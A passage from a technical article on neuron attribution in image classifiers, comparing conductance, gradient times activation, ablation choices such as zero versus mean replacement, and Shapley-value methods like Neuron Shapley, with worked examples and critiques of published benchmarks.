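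This doesn't show that relevance patching beats conductance, because Arora and colleagues tested a different version of integrated gradients on these neurons. Their version moves each activation directly from its baseline to its actual value, instead of moving the input and letting the activations follow. They call conductance "arguably the most principled application of IG to internals" and regret that recent benchmarks leave it out. Another popular variant does move the input, but multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation. In the earlier example with $F=y_1y_2$, that variant gives $y_1$ zero, which seems sensible for a neuron that ends where it started. But it gives $y_2$ a score of $\tfrac23$, so the scores no longer add up to the change in output, which is zero.

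Relevance patching also has a smaller advantage on a second benchmark, where the components are whole attention heads and blocks of neurons. Its average error over five tasks was 0.08, the same as for a plain method with one gradient, while the best version of integrated gradients had an average error of 0.10.

It is also unclear whether InceptionV1 would benefit from relevance patching. From mixed3a onwards, it consists of convolutions, ReLUs and pooling steps. A ReLU also multiplies its input by a gate, but that gate is either 0 or 1, so freezing it doesn't change the gradient. Freezing which input a max-pooling step selects doesn't change the gradient either. With a baseline of zero activation, relevance patching by these rules would therefore equal gradient times activation, and would saturate and overshoot in the same way. Arora and colleagues' proof of completeness wouldn't apply either,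 since it covers only layers without biases.

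## Ablation as a measure of importance and a check on attribution

Attribution scores estimate a neuron's contribution from gradients, whereas ablation measures it by experiment. A researcher overwrites the neuron's activation, runs the rest of the network again and records how the output changes. Many researchers judge attribution scores by how closely they match ablation results. But some choices in how the ablation is done can make a useless neuron look important or an important one look useless.

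### Carrying out an ablation

Write $F(x;\,y_j\leftarrow r)$ for the output on image $x$ when neuron $j$ has the value $r$ at every position. The effect of the ablation is

$$A_j(x)=F(x)-F(x;\,y_j\leftarrow r)$$

which is positive if the neuron was supporting the output. For the hypothetical stripes neuron in mixed4e, the procedure would be:

1. Choose where to intervene. Here it is the neuron's 14×14 map in the joined output of mixed4e, after the ReLU.
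2. Choose the replacement value $r$, such as zero or the neuron's average activation.
3. Choose the images, such as the 50 zebra photographs in ImageNet's validation set.
4. Run each image up to mixed4e, overwrite the neuron's map, and compute the remaining layers.
5. Compare the outcome with that of the intact network. It could be the zebra logit, accuracy on zebras or accuracy over all classes.

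Accuracy is a coarse measure of an ablation's effect. If an ablation lowers the zebra logit from 14 to 11 and the runner-up stays at 9, the prediction is still correct and accuracy doesn't change. The logit reflects every effect, including those too small to change the prediction. Ablation also requires a lot of compute at scale, since testing all 5,488 neurons on all 50,000 validation images would take about 274 million partial runs.

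Dhamdhere and colleagues switch a neuron off by setting its bias to $-\infty$, so that the ReLU always outputs zero. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, set its weights and bias to zero. The two methods are equivalent in the Lucid copy of InceptionV1 but not in the torchvision copy, where batch normalization comes between the convolution and the ReLU. Batch normalization subtracts a stored mean $\mu$, divides by a stored standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$. With the convolution's weights at zero, the neuron's activation is always $\max(0,\beta-\gamma\mu/\sigma)$, which may be well above zero. Overwriting the activation with zero after the ReLU avoids this problem.

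### What to put in the neuron's place

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 at every position on every image, and a neuron in the next layer receives that activation with a weight of 0.3. The first neuron carries no information about the image and only adds a constant 1.5 to the next neuron's input, as a bias would. Setting its activation to zero removes that 1.5, which may switch the next neuron off and cause errors, whereas replacing the activation with its mean, 5, changes nothing.

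Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, point out that replacing a neuron with any constant $r$ is the same as deleting it and adjusting the biases of the next layer:

$$b_k \;\rightarrow\; b_k + w_{jk}\,r$$

Zero ablation leaves the biases alone, while mean ablation moves the neuron's average contribution into them. (In a convolutional network the equivalence fails at the edges of the image, where filters overlap the zeros used as padding.)

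Whether the mean is a better choice than zero depends on the images used to compute it. Replacing the stripes neuron's activations with their average over zebra images hides its contribution. Its average over the whole validation set is only 0.008, so mean ablation with that value is practically the same as zero ablation. Zero is also a normal value for a neuron that is inactive on most images. The choice between zero and the overall mean matters most for neurons that are active nearly all the time, like the constant neuron. Even for these neurons, a map with the average value at every position may be unlike anything the next layer normally receives.

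Most of the recent work on this problem concerns language models. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) argues that if zero is an unusual activation for a component, setting it to zero can send a strong signal to later parts of the model, when the ablation was meant to send none. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value but uses it in its main experiments, then repeats them with the mean as a check. Another option is resampling, which replaces the component's activation with its activation on a different input. The component does produce this value, but the value carries information about the wrong input.

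*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes the constant that does the least damage:

$$r^*=\arg\min_r\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[L(x;\,y_j\leftarrow r)\big]$$

where $L$ is the model's loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The argument is that no constant tells the model anything about the input, so if zero causes a higher loss than $r^*$, the extra loss can't come from missing information. It must come from the replacement misleading later layers, which the paper calls spoofing. For the constant neuron above, 5 is one of the candidates, so the optimal loss can't be higher than the original one. The method doesn't remove spoofing entirely, because every possible value might convey something to the model.

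The result of an ablation experiment can depend on the replacement value. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only a selected group of components in a transformer and replaced everything else. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. Most components work against the predicted word, so setting them to zero makes the selected group look better than it is. By contrast, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zero ablation did more damage than mean ablation and that more components had to be kept to preserve performance. In small image classifiers, Amjad and colleagues found that networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training, held up better with zeros, perhaps because their training had included zeros. For other networks,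 the mean was sometimes better. No general correction converts zero-ablation results into mean-ablation results.

### Do attribution scores predict ablation effects?

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four attribution scores with zero ablation in InceptionV1. For each of 100 ImageNet validation images, they selected the ten neurons with the highest conductance. They ablated these one at a time and correlated the drops in the top class's logit with the conductances. They repeated this with the other three scores. They ran a similar test on a small text network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

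| Score | InceptionV1 | Sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Conductance, the score the paper introduces, comes second in both columns. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute this to an "artifactual" advantage for gradient times activation, because removing one neuron at a time is much like computing a gradient in one big step.

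Suppose two neurons have activations $y_1=y_2=1$ and the output is $\min(y_1+y_2,1)$. Ablating either one leaves the output at 1, so both have an ablation effect of zero. The output is saturated, so gradient times activation is also zero for both. It matches the single ablations exactly but misses the effect of ablating both neurons, which reduces the output from 1 to 0. If both activations rise together from zero, each neuron has a conductance of 0.5, and the two conductances add up to the full change of 1.

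But the agreement isn't guaranteed. In the earlier threshold example, where the output is $\max(y-1,0)$ and $y=1+\epsilon$, ablation lowers the output by $\epsilon$. Conductance gives this value, but gradient times activation overstates it as $1+\epsilon$. If InceptionV1 had many neurons like this, the correlation would have been lower. The observed value of 0.92 therefore shows that the network's logits respond almost linearly to the removal of these neurons. It is good evidence for using gradient times activation, which takes less compute, to predict the effect of removing a single neuron. It doesn't show that gradient times activation is better at dividing credit among neurons that can compensate for each other's removal.

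The test also puts conductance at a disadvantage unrelated to gradients, because conductance uses a black image as its baseline rather than zero activation. A neuron that is as active on a black image as on the photograph may have near-zero conductance but a large ablation effect.

A more basic problem is how Dhamdhere and colleagues chose the neurons. By their description, they tested each score only on the ten neurons it ranked highest. The correlation therefore measures whether a score orders those ten correctly, not whether they are the most important neurons. A score whose top ten were all trivial could still get a correlation of 1. The four scores were also probably tested on different neurons, so the correlations of 0.92 and 0.79 aren't directly comparable. Testing every score on the same set, such as all 832 neurons of mixed4e, would solve both problems.

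A second test partly makes up for this. Dhamdhere and colleagues ablated high-conductance neurons until the network changed its prediction. This took 3.7 ablations on average and at most 16, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten. Ablating the ten neurons with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 images. One likely reason for the difference is that internal influence ignores how active a neuron is. Some of its top neurons may already have been inactive, so ablating them would change nothing. However, Dhamdhere and colleagues do not report this figure for gradient times activation, conductance's closest rival, or for randomly chosen neurons.

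The 0.99 correlation for the sentiment network is less impressive than it looks, because after max-pooling only one layer of ten neurons separates the neurons' activations from the output, leaving little nonlinearity to make a linear estimate inaccurate. The negative correlation for internal influence is more informative. Dhamdhere and colleagues trace it to a factor that conductance includes but internal influence omits, and which was mostly negative in this network.

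Their third test was the feature-selection study, in which a linear classifier had to tell five classes apart using a few high-scoring neurons. The earlier averages hide a large difference between sets of classes. The random set below consisted of matchstick, meerkat, ruffed grouse, cheeseburger and toaster:

| Score used to choose neurons | Boats and ships, 5 neurons | Boats and ships, 20 neurons | Random set, 5 neurons | Random set, 20 neurons |
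|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 37.8% | 54.9% | 54.8% | 69.1% |
| Internal influence | 45.1% | 68.3% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Gradient times activation | 32.9% | 69.5% | 67.9% | 88.1% |
| Conductance | 48.8% | 79.3% | 88.1% | 94.1% |

With five neurons, conductance's advantage is much greater on the random set than on the boats. With 15 neurons, internal influence beat conductance on the boats, 72.0% to 70.7%, but these percentages are consistent with a test set of 82 images, in which case the difference is a single image. A neuron chosen for meerkats also had high conductance on photographs of titis, a kind of monkey, which suggests that the neuron responds to something the two animals share. The abstract of Dhamdhere and colleagues' later version gives feature selection as the paper's empirical evaluation and doesn't mention ablation, although only an intervention such as ablation can test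 whether the network uses the neurons.

Shrikumar and colleagues designed a fairer ablation test, on a small classifier of handwritten digits. They replaced each neuron's activation with its activation on a black image, which is also the reference point of the scores. They tested every method on the same neurons, the 10% of a layer whose activations differed most from those on the black image, and reset them all at once. The error is the absolute difference between the change in output and the sum of the neurons' scores, averaged over images. (Here, a neuron is a single position of a channel.)

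| Score | Error, first layer | Error, second layer | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times difference from reference | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 s |
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 s |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 s |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 s |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 s |

Using ten times as many steps didn't make conductance more accurate, so the error doesn't come from approximating the integral. Completeness guarantees that the scores of all the neurons in a layer add up to the effect of resetting them all, but the scores of a tenth of the neurons need not add up to the effect of resetting that tenth.

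Only DeepLIFT's default rules do noticeably better, because of the RevealCancel rule. This advantage probably wouldn't carry over to InceptionV1, where RevealCancel would hardly apply. Shrikumar and colleagues also warn against concluding from this one network that the simplest score is as good as conductance, since the simplest score is still vulnerable to saturation.

### Neurons that matter for a few classes

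Ablating one neuron rarely changes a network's overall accuracy much. Zhou and colleagues showed how misleading this can be when they ablated neurons one at a time in AlexNet and ResNet18, which they had trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

One neuron in the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet responded to beds. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Ablating a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. More than half of the neurons in that layer caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class when ablated, but no neuron in the three plotted layers lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. A 50-point loss in one class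 out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points.

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models*, report an even more extreme case. They ablated a neuron in the last convolutional layer of an ImageNet classifier that their automatic method had described as "a dip or spread made from mashed avocado", and accuracy on guacamole fell by 84%. If that means percentage points on the standard validation set, the network classified 42 fewer of the 50 guacamole photographs correctly, which by itself lowered overall accuracy by 0.08 points.

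Individual results like these are convincing, but when statistics take the worst-hit class for every neuron, the drops they report can be due to chance. Suppose an ablation had no systematic effect and only changed whether the network was right on a random 5% of images, in either direction. With 200 images per class, as in the Places validation set, a class's accuracy would typically move by about 1.6 percentage points, and the worst of 365 classes would lose about 5. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so if the experiment were repeated on InceptionV1, the worst of the 1,000 classes would lose about 10 points by chance alone.

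Zhou and colleagues included a control for this. They randomly rotated a layer's activations so that each new coordinate was a mixture of neurons, then ablated one coordinate and rotated back. Picking the worst class inflates the drops for mixtures just as it does for neurons, but ablating a neuron still caused larger drops in single classes than ablating a mixture, in both AlexNet and ResNet18. The difference in overall accuracy between the two kinds of ablation was tiny.

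Information about what activates a neuron also helps to predict which class ablating it will harm most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on neurons from three copies of AlexNet and tested it on two others. It identified the most harmed class for about 38% of neurons, compared with about 0.3% for guessing among 365 classes. The classifier was about equally accurate whether it was given the neuron's match with labelled visual concepts, its correlation with class probabilities or its class selectivity. The paper ranks the concept labels first, at 38.67% against 38.28% and 38.08%, but the highest and lowest scores differ by only three of the 512 test neurons.

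Training methods affect how concentrated this information is. Zhou and colleagues found that applying dropout to whole channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer made the worst class drops there much smaller, and that batch normalization also reduced them. Szegedy and colleagues trained InceptionV1 with dropout on the averaged channels of mixed5b, which may have spread class information across that layer. Only the torchvision copy has batch normalization, so its neurons could be less specialized than those of the Lucid copy.

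With several neurons, the effect on a class grows quickly. Zhou and colleagues removed neurons greedily, each time taking the one that hurt a chosen class most. On average, removing five neurons lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while random neurons made a negligible difference. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) ran the experiment in both directions on one layer of 512 neurons in a scene classifier, and measured how well the network could tell a single class from the rest (guessing gives 50%):

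| Neurons removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

In the last two rows, removing the 20 neurons tests whether they are necessary, and removing the other 492 tests whether the 20 are sufficient. For ski resorts, the 20 are necessary and nearly sufficient. The same held on average over all classes: removing a class's top 20 neurons reduced accuracy to 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6 points. Removing the least important neurons could improve accuracy on a single class, presumably because some of them had supported competing classes.

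### Neurons that back each other up

In the example with $\min(y_1+y_2,1)$, ablating either neuron has no effect because the other alone is enough to produce the same output. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found similar redundancy in trained networks, where several neurons represented the same feature. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, removing two neurons together often did more damage than removing each one separately did in total.

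Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, removed random halves of each layer in small convolutional networks, repeating the draw 100 times. In a network trained on handwritten Japanese characters, ablating the first layer this way lowered accuracy by 30.9 points on the worst-hit class and by 0.4 on the least affected. They suggest one possible reason is that redundancy protects some classes better than others. They also warn that a large effect is hard to interpret, since a neuron might be important in itself or just part of an important path.

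Amjad and colleagues used cumulative ablation to address redundancy. They ranked the neurons of fully connected networks by some property, removed them one after another from the bottom or the top of the ranking, and tracked the classification error. If the property reflects importance, removing neurons from the bottom should raise the error less than random removal does, and removing them from the top should raise it more. They averaged the results over 35 to 50 separately trained networks per setting.

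One property was mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a neuron is active reduces uncertainty about the image's class. When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the neurons of a digit classifier together, removing the least informative neurons did more damage than removing random ones. But when they ranked each layer separately, the more informative neurons were generally more important.

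This is a case of Simpson's paradox, where a trend within groups reverses when the groups are pooled. Neurons in the first layer detect general features that say little about the class individually, but the second layer builds its class-specific neurons from them. Second-layer neurons are more informative and more redundant. A pooled ranking therefore puts much of the first layer at the bottom, and removing it deprives the second layer of its inputs. (The pattern was weak or absent in networks with batch normalization or with sigmoid activation functions.)

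The warning applies to InceptionV1 because the scale of the scores can differ between mixed layers. For a given image, conductances add up to the same total in every layer. When that total is positive, the 256 neurons of mixed3a therefore have a higher average score than the 1,024 neurons of mixed5b. Ranking neurons within each layer is safer.

Cumulative ablation can also reveal how much redundancy a layer has. In a network that Amjad and colleagues trained on small colour photographs, about 70 of the 250 neurons in the third hidden layer were active. Removing these 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify, and removing all the others made almost no difference. In the fourth layer, they had to remove about 250 of the 500 neurons to destroy this ability, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance. Ablating the fourth layer's neurons one at a time would probably have made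 most of the 250 look dispensable.

However, the outcome depends on the order of removal. If two neurons duplicate each other, the first one removed appears unimportant and the second appears essential. Averaging each neuron's effect over many orders removes this dependence, which is the idea behind Shapley values.

### Weight size as a shortcut

Since ablation is slow, many methods for shrinking networks use the size of the weights as a substitute and delete the smallest ones. But in a network with ReLUs, the size of the weights doesn't measure importance in general. If we multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes exactly the same function. Any link between size and importance must come from how training sets the weights.

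There is some evidence of such a link for whole neurons. Zhou and colleagues summed the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights in AlexNet. Of the properties they compared, only this sum predicted which neurons would reduce overall accuracy when ablated. It was also a good predictor of the largest drop in accuracy for a single class.

The link between size and importance appears weaker for individual weights. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, use "neuron" for a single weight, so their results don't apply directly to channels. They ranked a network's weights by absolute size and by how much accuracy changed when they set each one to zero, then divided both rankings into tenths. The top tenths overlapped by slightly more than 25% at best, which is low but above the 10% expected from two unrelated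 rankings. (Their printed formula can't be the quantity in their plots, because its average over the ten intervals is always 1. The plots apparently show the share of weights in the same tenth of both rankings.) They also acknowledge that removing one weight from a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise, which would lower the overlap even if size and importance were closely related.

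Chen and colleagues then disturbed a whole tenth of the weights at once. When they divided the largest tenth of ResNet-18's weights by a constant, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image collection fell by 79%, compared with 3% for a random tenth. But division changes large weights more than small ones. When they added the same amount to every weight instead, the figures were 45% and 6%, which is a fairer comparison and still a large gap. (The table calls these percentage points, but for their other dataset it lists drops of more than 60 when the plots put accuracy at about 40%, so they may be relative.)

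In a third experiment, Chen and colleagues permanently set a tenth of the weights to zero and retrained the rest for 20 epochs. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 recovered unless the tenth removed contained the largest weights, in which case their CIFAR-10 accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing. Most of the lasting damage came from removing a narrow band around the largest 0.1% of weights. The networks recovered nearly fully after losing other parts of the top tenth.

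If a network is retrained after ablation, the result measures how well it can learn to do without the removed filters rather than how much it relied on them, and the two can differ greatly. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, VGG19 lost about 80% of the filters in its most important layers and still recovered to within four percentage points of its original performance after retraining. The removed filters had been useful before the ablation, but the remaining ones were able to take over their function.

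## Importance of neurons in combination

In a hypothetical network, two neurons, A and B, help to recognize a zebra. Performance is 1 if the network recognizes the zebra and 0 if it doesn't. If either neuron alone is enough, ablating them one at a time gives both a score of 0, as in the earlier examples of redundancy. If the network needs both neurons, ablating either one reduces performance to 0, so each gets a score of 1, and the scores add up to twice the network's original performance.

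The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s for dividing a group's winnings among its members, avoids both results. Start with both neurons ablated, restore them one at a time in every possible order, and record how much each adds when it arrives:

| Order | Either suffices: A | Either suffices: B | Both required: A | Both required: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
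| B, then A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

In both cases the scores are one half each and add up to 1.

### The formula and its axioms

Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ neurons and $V(S)$ the network's performance when only the neurons in $S$ are working. The Shapley value of neuron $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

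The binomial coefficient is the number of subsets of a given size. The formula therefore averages the neuron's contribution over all subsets of each size, and then averages over the sizes. With two neurons, it gives

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\big[V(\{A\})-V(\emptyset)\big]+\tfrac12\big[V(\{A,B\})-V(\{B\})\big]$$

which is $\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(0)$ when either neuron suffices and $\tfrac12(0)+\tfrac12(1)$ when the network needs both.

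No other formula satisfies all four of these axioms:

- the values add up to $V(N)-V(\emptyset)$ (efficiency);
- a neuron that never changes the performance, whichever others are working, gets zero;
- two neurons that make the same difference to every subset of the others get the same value (symmetry);
- if the performance is a sum of two measures, each neuron's value is the sum of its values for the two (additivity).

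The proof starts from simple performance measures, which equal 1 if every neuron in a group $R$ is working and 0 otherwise. For these, the first three axioms imply that each member of the group must receive $1/|R|$ and every other neuron 0. Any performance measure is a weighted sum of these simple ones, so additivity determines the division for all of them. For example, "either suffices" is the measure for A, plus the measure for B, minus the measure for A and B together, which gives A a value of $1-\tfrac12=\tfrac12$.

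Much of the argument therefore depends on additivity, which is also the axiom that critics question most. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) lists three axioms and quotes a game theory textbook that calls additivity "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Additivity is easy to defend for accuracy, at least, because accuracy over a set of images is an average over the images, and additivity only requires that a neuron's value for the set be the average of its values for each image.

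### Neuron Shapley

The exact calculation is hopeless for a real network, since 5,488 neurons have about $10^{1652}$ subsets. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, developed an approximation and applied it to Inception-v3, a later and larger network than InceptionV1, with 17,216 neurons before the logits. They ablate a neuron by holding it at its mean. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Put all the neurons in a random order.
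2. Starting from the full network, ablate them one after another in that order. The drop in performance at each step is one sample of that neuron's contribution.
3. Stop when performance falls below a threshold, and count the contributions of all the remaining neurons as zero.
4. Update each neuron's average contribution and a confidence interval around it.
5. Repeat with new orders, but take further samples only for neurons whose interval still contains the $k$-th largest value. Stop when no such neurons are left.

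The last step treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best slot machines without wasting many plays on the others. With $k=100$, the algorithm concentrates its sampling on neurons whose place in the top 100 is still uncertain. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 neurons, this took 8.7% of the samples that plain random ordering needed, and the values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988. Stopping early saved roughly another factor of ten.

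The values are much more reliable for the top neurons than for the rest. After $t$ samples with variance $s^2$, the margin of error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2s^2\ln(2/\delta)}{t}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(t-1)}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted probability of an error. Ghorbani and Zou used $\delta=0.1$ and about 3,000 orders, so the second term alone comes to 0.23 percentage points of accuracy. The average neuron's value is only about 0.004 points. They note that the margin is pessimistic, and the SqueezeNet comparison supports them, but it would be unwise to read much into the difference between the neurons ranked 5,000th and 6,000th.

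Removing the ten neurons with the highest values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, removing 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing 30 lowered it to the level of random guessing. Removing 20 random neurons made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou measured these drops on 25,000 validation images that they had not used to compute the values.

This shows that a few neurons are necessary, but the others are needed too. Removing a random tenth of Inception-v3's neurons also destroys its performance. A random tenth contains, on average, only three of the top 30, and the network keeps half of its accuracy without its top ten. Removing the other 1,700 or so neurons in that tenth must therefore do considerable damage, even though nearly all of them have values close to zero.

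More of the top 100 neurons were in early layers than in late ones. Ghorbani and Zou describe the early neurons as responding to white or black areas and to vertical stripes, and the later ones as responding to colourfulness or crowded scenes. They based these descriptions on inspecting the pictures themselves. Later layers all depend on the early ones, so it makes sense that damage to the early ones would affect most classes.

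### Single classes and rival rankings

To find neurons that matter for one class, Ghorbani and Zou set $V$ to the share of that class's images that the network recognizes. They excluded the 20% of neurons that contributed most to overall accuracy. For carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells, removing the top 40 of the remaining neurons sharply reduced recognition of the class but left overall accuracy intact. These neurons were mostly in deeper layers. One of the top neurons for zebras responded to diagonal stripes. For dumbbells, one responded to dumbbell-like shapes and another to people with visible arms, presumably because photographs of dumbbells often show someone lifting them.

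Shapley values found more damaging neurons than rankings by the size of a neuron's weights, by the strength of its response or by single ablation. Ghorbani and Zou also compared them with conductance in several experiments:

| Experiment | Shapley values | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons removed to reduce Inception-v3 to guessing | 30 | about 60 |
| Carousels recognized after removing 10 neurons | 20% | 64% |
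| Carousels recognized after removing 20 neurons | 8% | 40% |
| Accuracy of a gender classifier after removing harmful neurons (84.9% before) | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Neurons removed to block an attack on Inception-v3 | 16 | 20 |
| Accuracy on ordinary images after blocking the attack | 67% | 53.2% |

The gender classifier, SqueezeNet, made most of its errors on the faces of Black women. Removing the neurons with the most negative values raised its accuracy on those faces from 54.7% to 81.9%. The attack changed images slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that a new attack designed for the repaired network would still succeed. The values computed for the original attack had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with those for accuracy, so a neuron's rank depends heavily on the choice of $V$.

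Shapley values do best in every comparison, but the comparisons favour them. Most of the tests measure accuracy, and Shapley values measure contributions to accuracy, whereas conductance measures contributions to a logit. For the overall ranking, Ghorbani and Zou also averaged conductance over only 100 images. The carousel test used the same 25 images for both methods, but it covered one class and had only 25 test images, so the gap after removing ten neurons is 11 photographs. Ghorbani and Zou didn't include the greedy removal that Zhou and colleagues used, which would have been harder to beat.

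### Cost

Computing the values for Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Ghorbani and Zou report that conductance took 19 hours and conclude that the two methods cost about the same. But they computed conductance separately for each neuron, which the formula from Shrikumar and colleagues makes unnecessary. With 100 images and 50 steps, that formula needs about 5,000 forward and backward passes for all the neurons together. The Shapley run needed 45 million forward passes by Ghorbani and Zou's count, each on a batch of 128 images. (Their own figures of 3,000 orders and at most about 1,500 removals per order give 4.5 million, which is still far more.)

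Shapley values are even harder to compute for large models. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) computed them for Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 large blocks called experts. With 1,000 random orders, this took almost nine days on one graphics processor. Researchers still use the method despite the computing time. For example, *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses it to select neurons in networks that learn a series of tasks.

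### Averaging over damaged networks

The formula gives every subset size the same total weight, so half of the weight falls on networks that have lost more than half of their neurons. It isn't obvious why the behaviour of such damaged networks should count. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, found simple cases in which equal weighting gives the less influential input feature the larger score, and proposed learning the weights from data. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that some subsets of input features should not count at all. Kumar and colleagues add that a model's output on inputs unlike its training data may be irrelevant to how it handles ordinary ones. All three works are about input features, but the last argument applies equally to a hidden layer that receives a combination of activations that did not occur in training.

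For Inception-v3, the worst of these networks hardly affect the result. Once a tenth of the neurons are missing, accuracy is already so low that removing one more changes little, and the algorithm counts the change as zero anyway. In practice, then, the values describe contributions to networks with at least about 90% of their neurons. (Stopping early also leaves some credit undistributed. Ghorbani and Zou give the threshold as 20% accuracy in one appendix and 10% in another, so up to 20 of the 74 points may belong to nobody.)

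Some damage to the network is also unavoidable. When either of two neurons, A and B, is enough on its own, we can discover that A matters only by looking at the network without B. A method that considered only the intact network would again give both neurons zero importance.

### Equal credit can hide a mechanism

The table of orders at the start has an awkward feature. Two neurons that can replace each other get exactly the same values as two neurons that need each other. Someone who sees only the two halves can't tell which situation produced them, although the single ablations, 0 and 0 or 1 and 1, distinguish them immediately. Dixit and colleagues make the same point about redundancy in general and suggest analysing pairs of neurons. For two neurons, the interaction is

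$$V(\{A,B\})-V(\{A\})-V(\{B\})+V(\emptyset)$$

which is −1 when either suffices and +1 when the network needs both.

Duplicates also change the scores of other neurons. Suppose the network needs A and B, so each has a value of ½, and we then add C, an exact stand-in for B. The network now needs A and at least one of B and C. A makes the difference unless it is added first, so its value rises to ⅔, while B and C get ⅙ each. Together B and C have a value of ⅓, less than the ½ that B had alone, even though their function is unchanged and the network still needs it. Kumar and colleagues derived the same result for duplicate input features.

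With ten stand-ins for B instead of two, A would get $\tfrac{10}{11}$ and each stand-in less than 0.01. A list of the top neurons would then include A and might omit the other half of the mechanism. This is a concern in InceptionV1, where Olah and colleagues found a car feature spread over several neurons. Giving the whole group a single value would solve the problem, but only if we already knew which neurons belonged to the group.

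### Critical pathways

A pathway is a set of neurons, usually from many layers, that carries the network's response to a particular image. One way to find it is to prune the network, looking for the smallest set of neurons that preserves the output. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) showed that pruning can select neurons that were inactive on the image.

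This can happen with just two neurons. Suppose neuron P has an activation of 1, neuron Q in a later layer computes $\max(0,1-P)$, and the output is $P+Q$. In the intact network, Q is zero and the output is 1. If we remove P, Q rises to 1 and the output is still 1. Pruning could therefore keep Q and discard P, even though P produced the original output.

Khakzar and colleagues wrote a pruning algorithm that deliberately removes active neurons first. When they applied it to VGG16 on 1,000 ImageNet images and kept 10% of the neurons, about 69% of the remaining neurons had been inactive in the intact network. Because they designed the algorithm to fail, this figure shows what the pruning objective allows rather than what usually happens. With a previously published pruning method, only about 8% of the remaining neurons had been inactive, provided the search started from the full network.

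Their alternative is to score the neurons and keep the highest-scoring ones. One score is the absolute value of gradient times activation. The other is integrated gradients on a layer's activations, which all rise together from zero. They present the second as an approximation to the Shapley value, but the approximation can be poor, as in the earlier example with $\min(y_1,y_2)$.

Both scores are zero for an inactive neuron, and the exact Shapley value is too if we combine a neuron only with others in its own layer. Ghorbani and Zou reject this restriction because it ignores interactions between layers, and instead ablate neurons from all layers in one random order. In the example, their approach gives P and Q half the credit each. That is reasonable if we want to know which neurons the network can fall back on, but Q did not contribute to the response we want to explain.

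To check what the pathways encode, Khakzar and colleagues then synthesized an image that maximized the output while only the pathway was working. For a photograph of figs, the pathways chosen by score produced recognizable figs with 2% of the neurons, whereas most of those found by pruning produced something like noise. They also proved that if we freeze all neurons outside such a pathway at their current activations, the network is exactly linear in a small region around the image. Its gradient then gives a stable map of the pixels that the pathway uses. But the proof requires only that the selected neurons be active, so linearity is not evidence that they are the important ones.

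### Neuron paths in vision transformers

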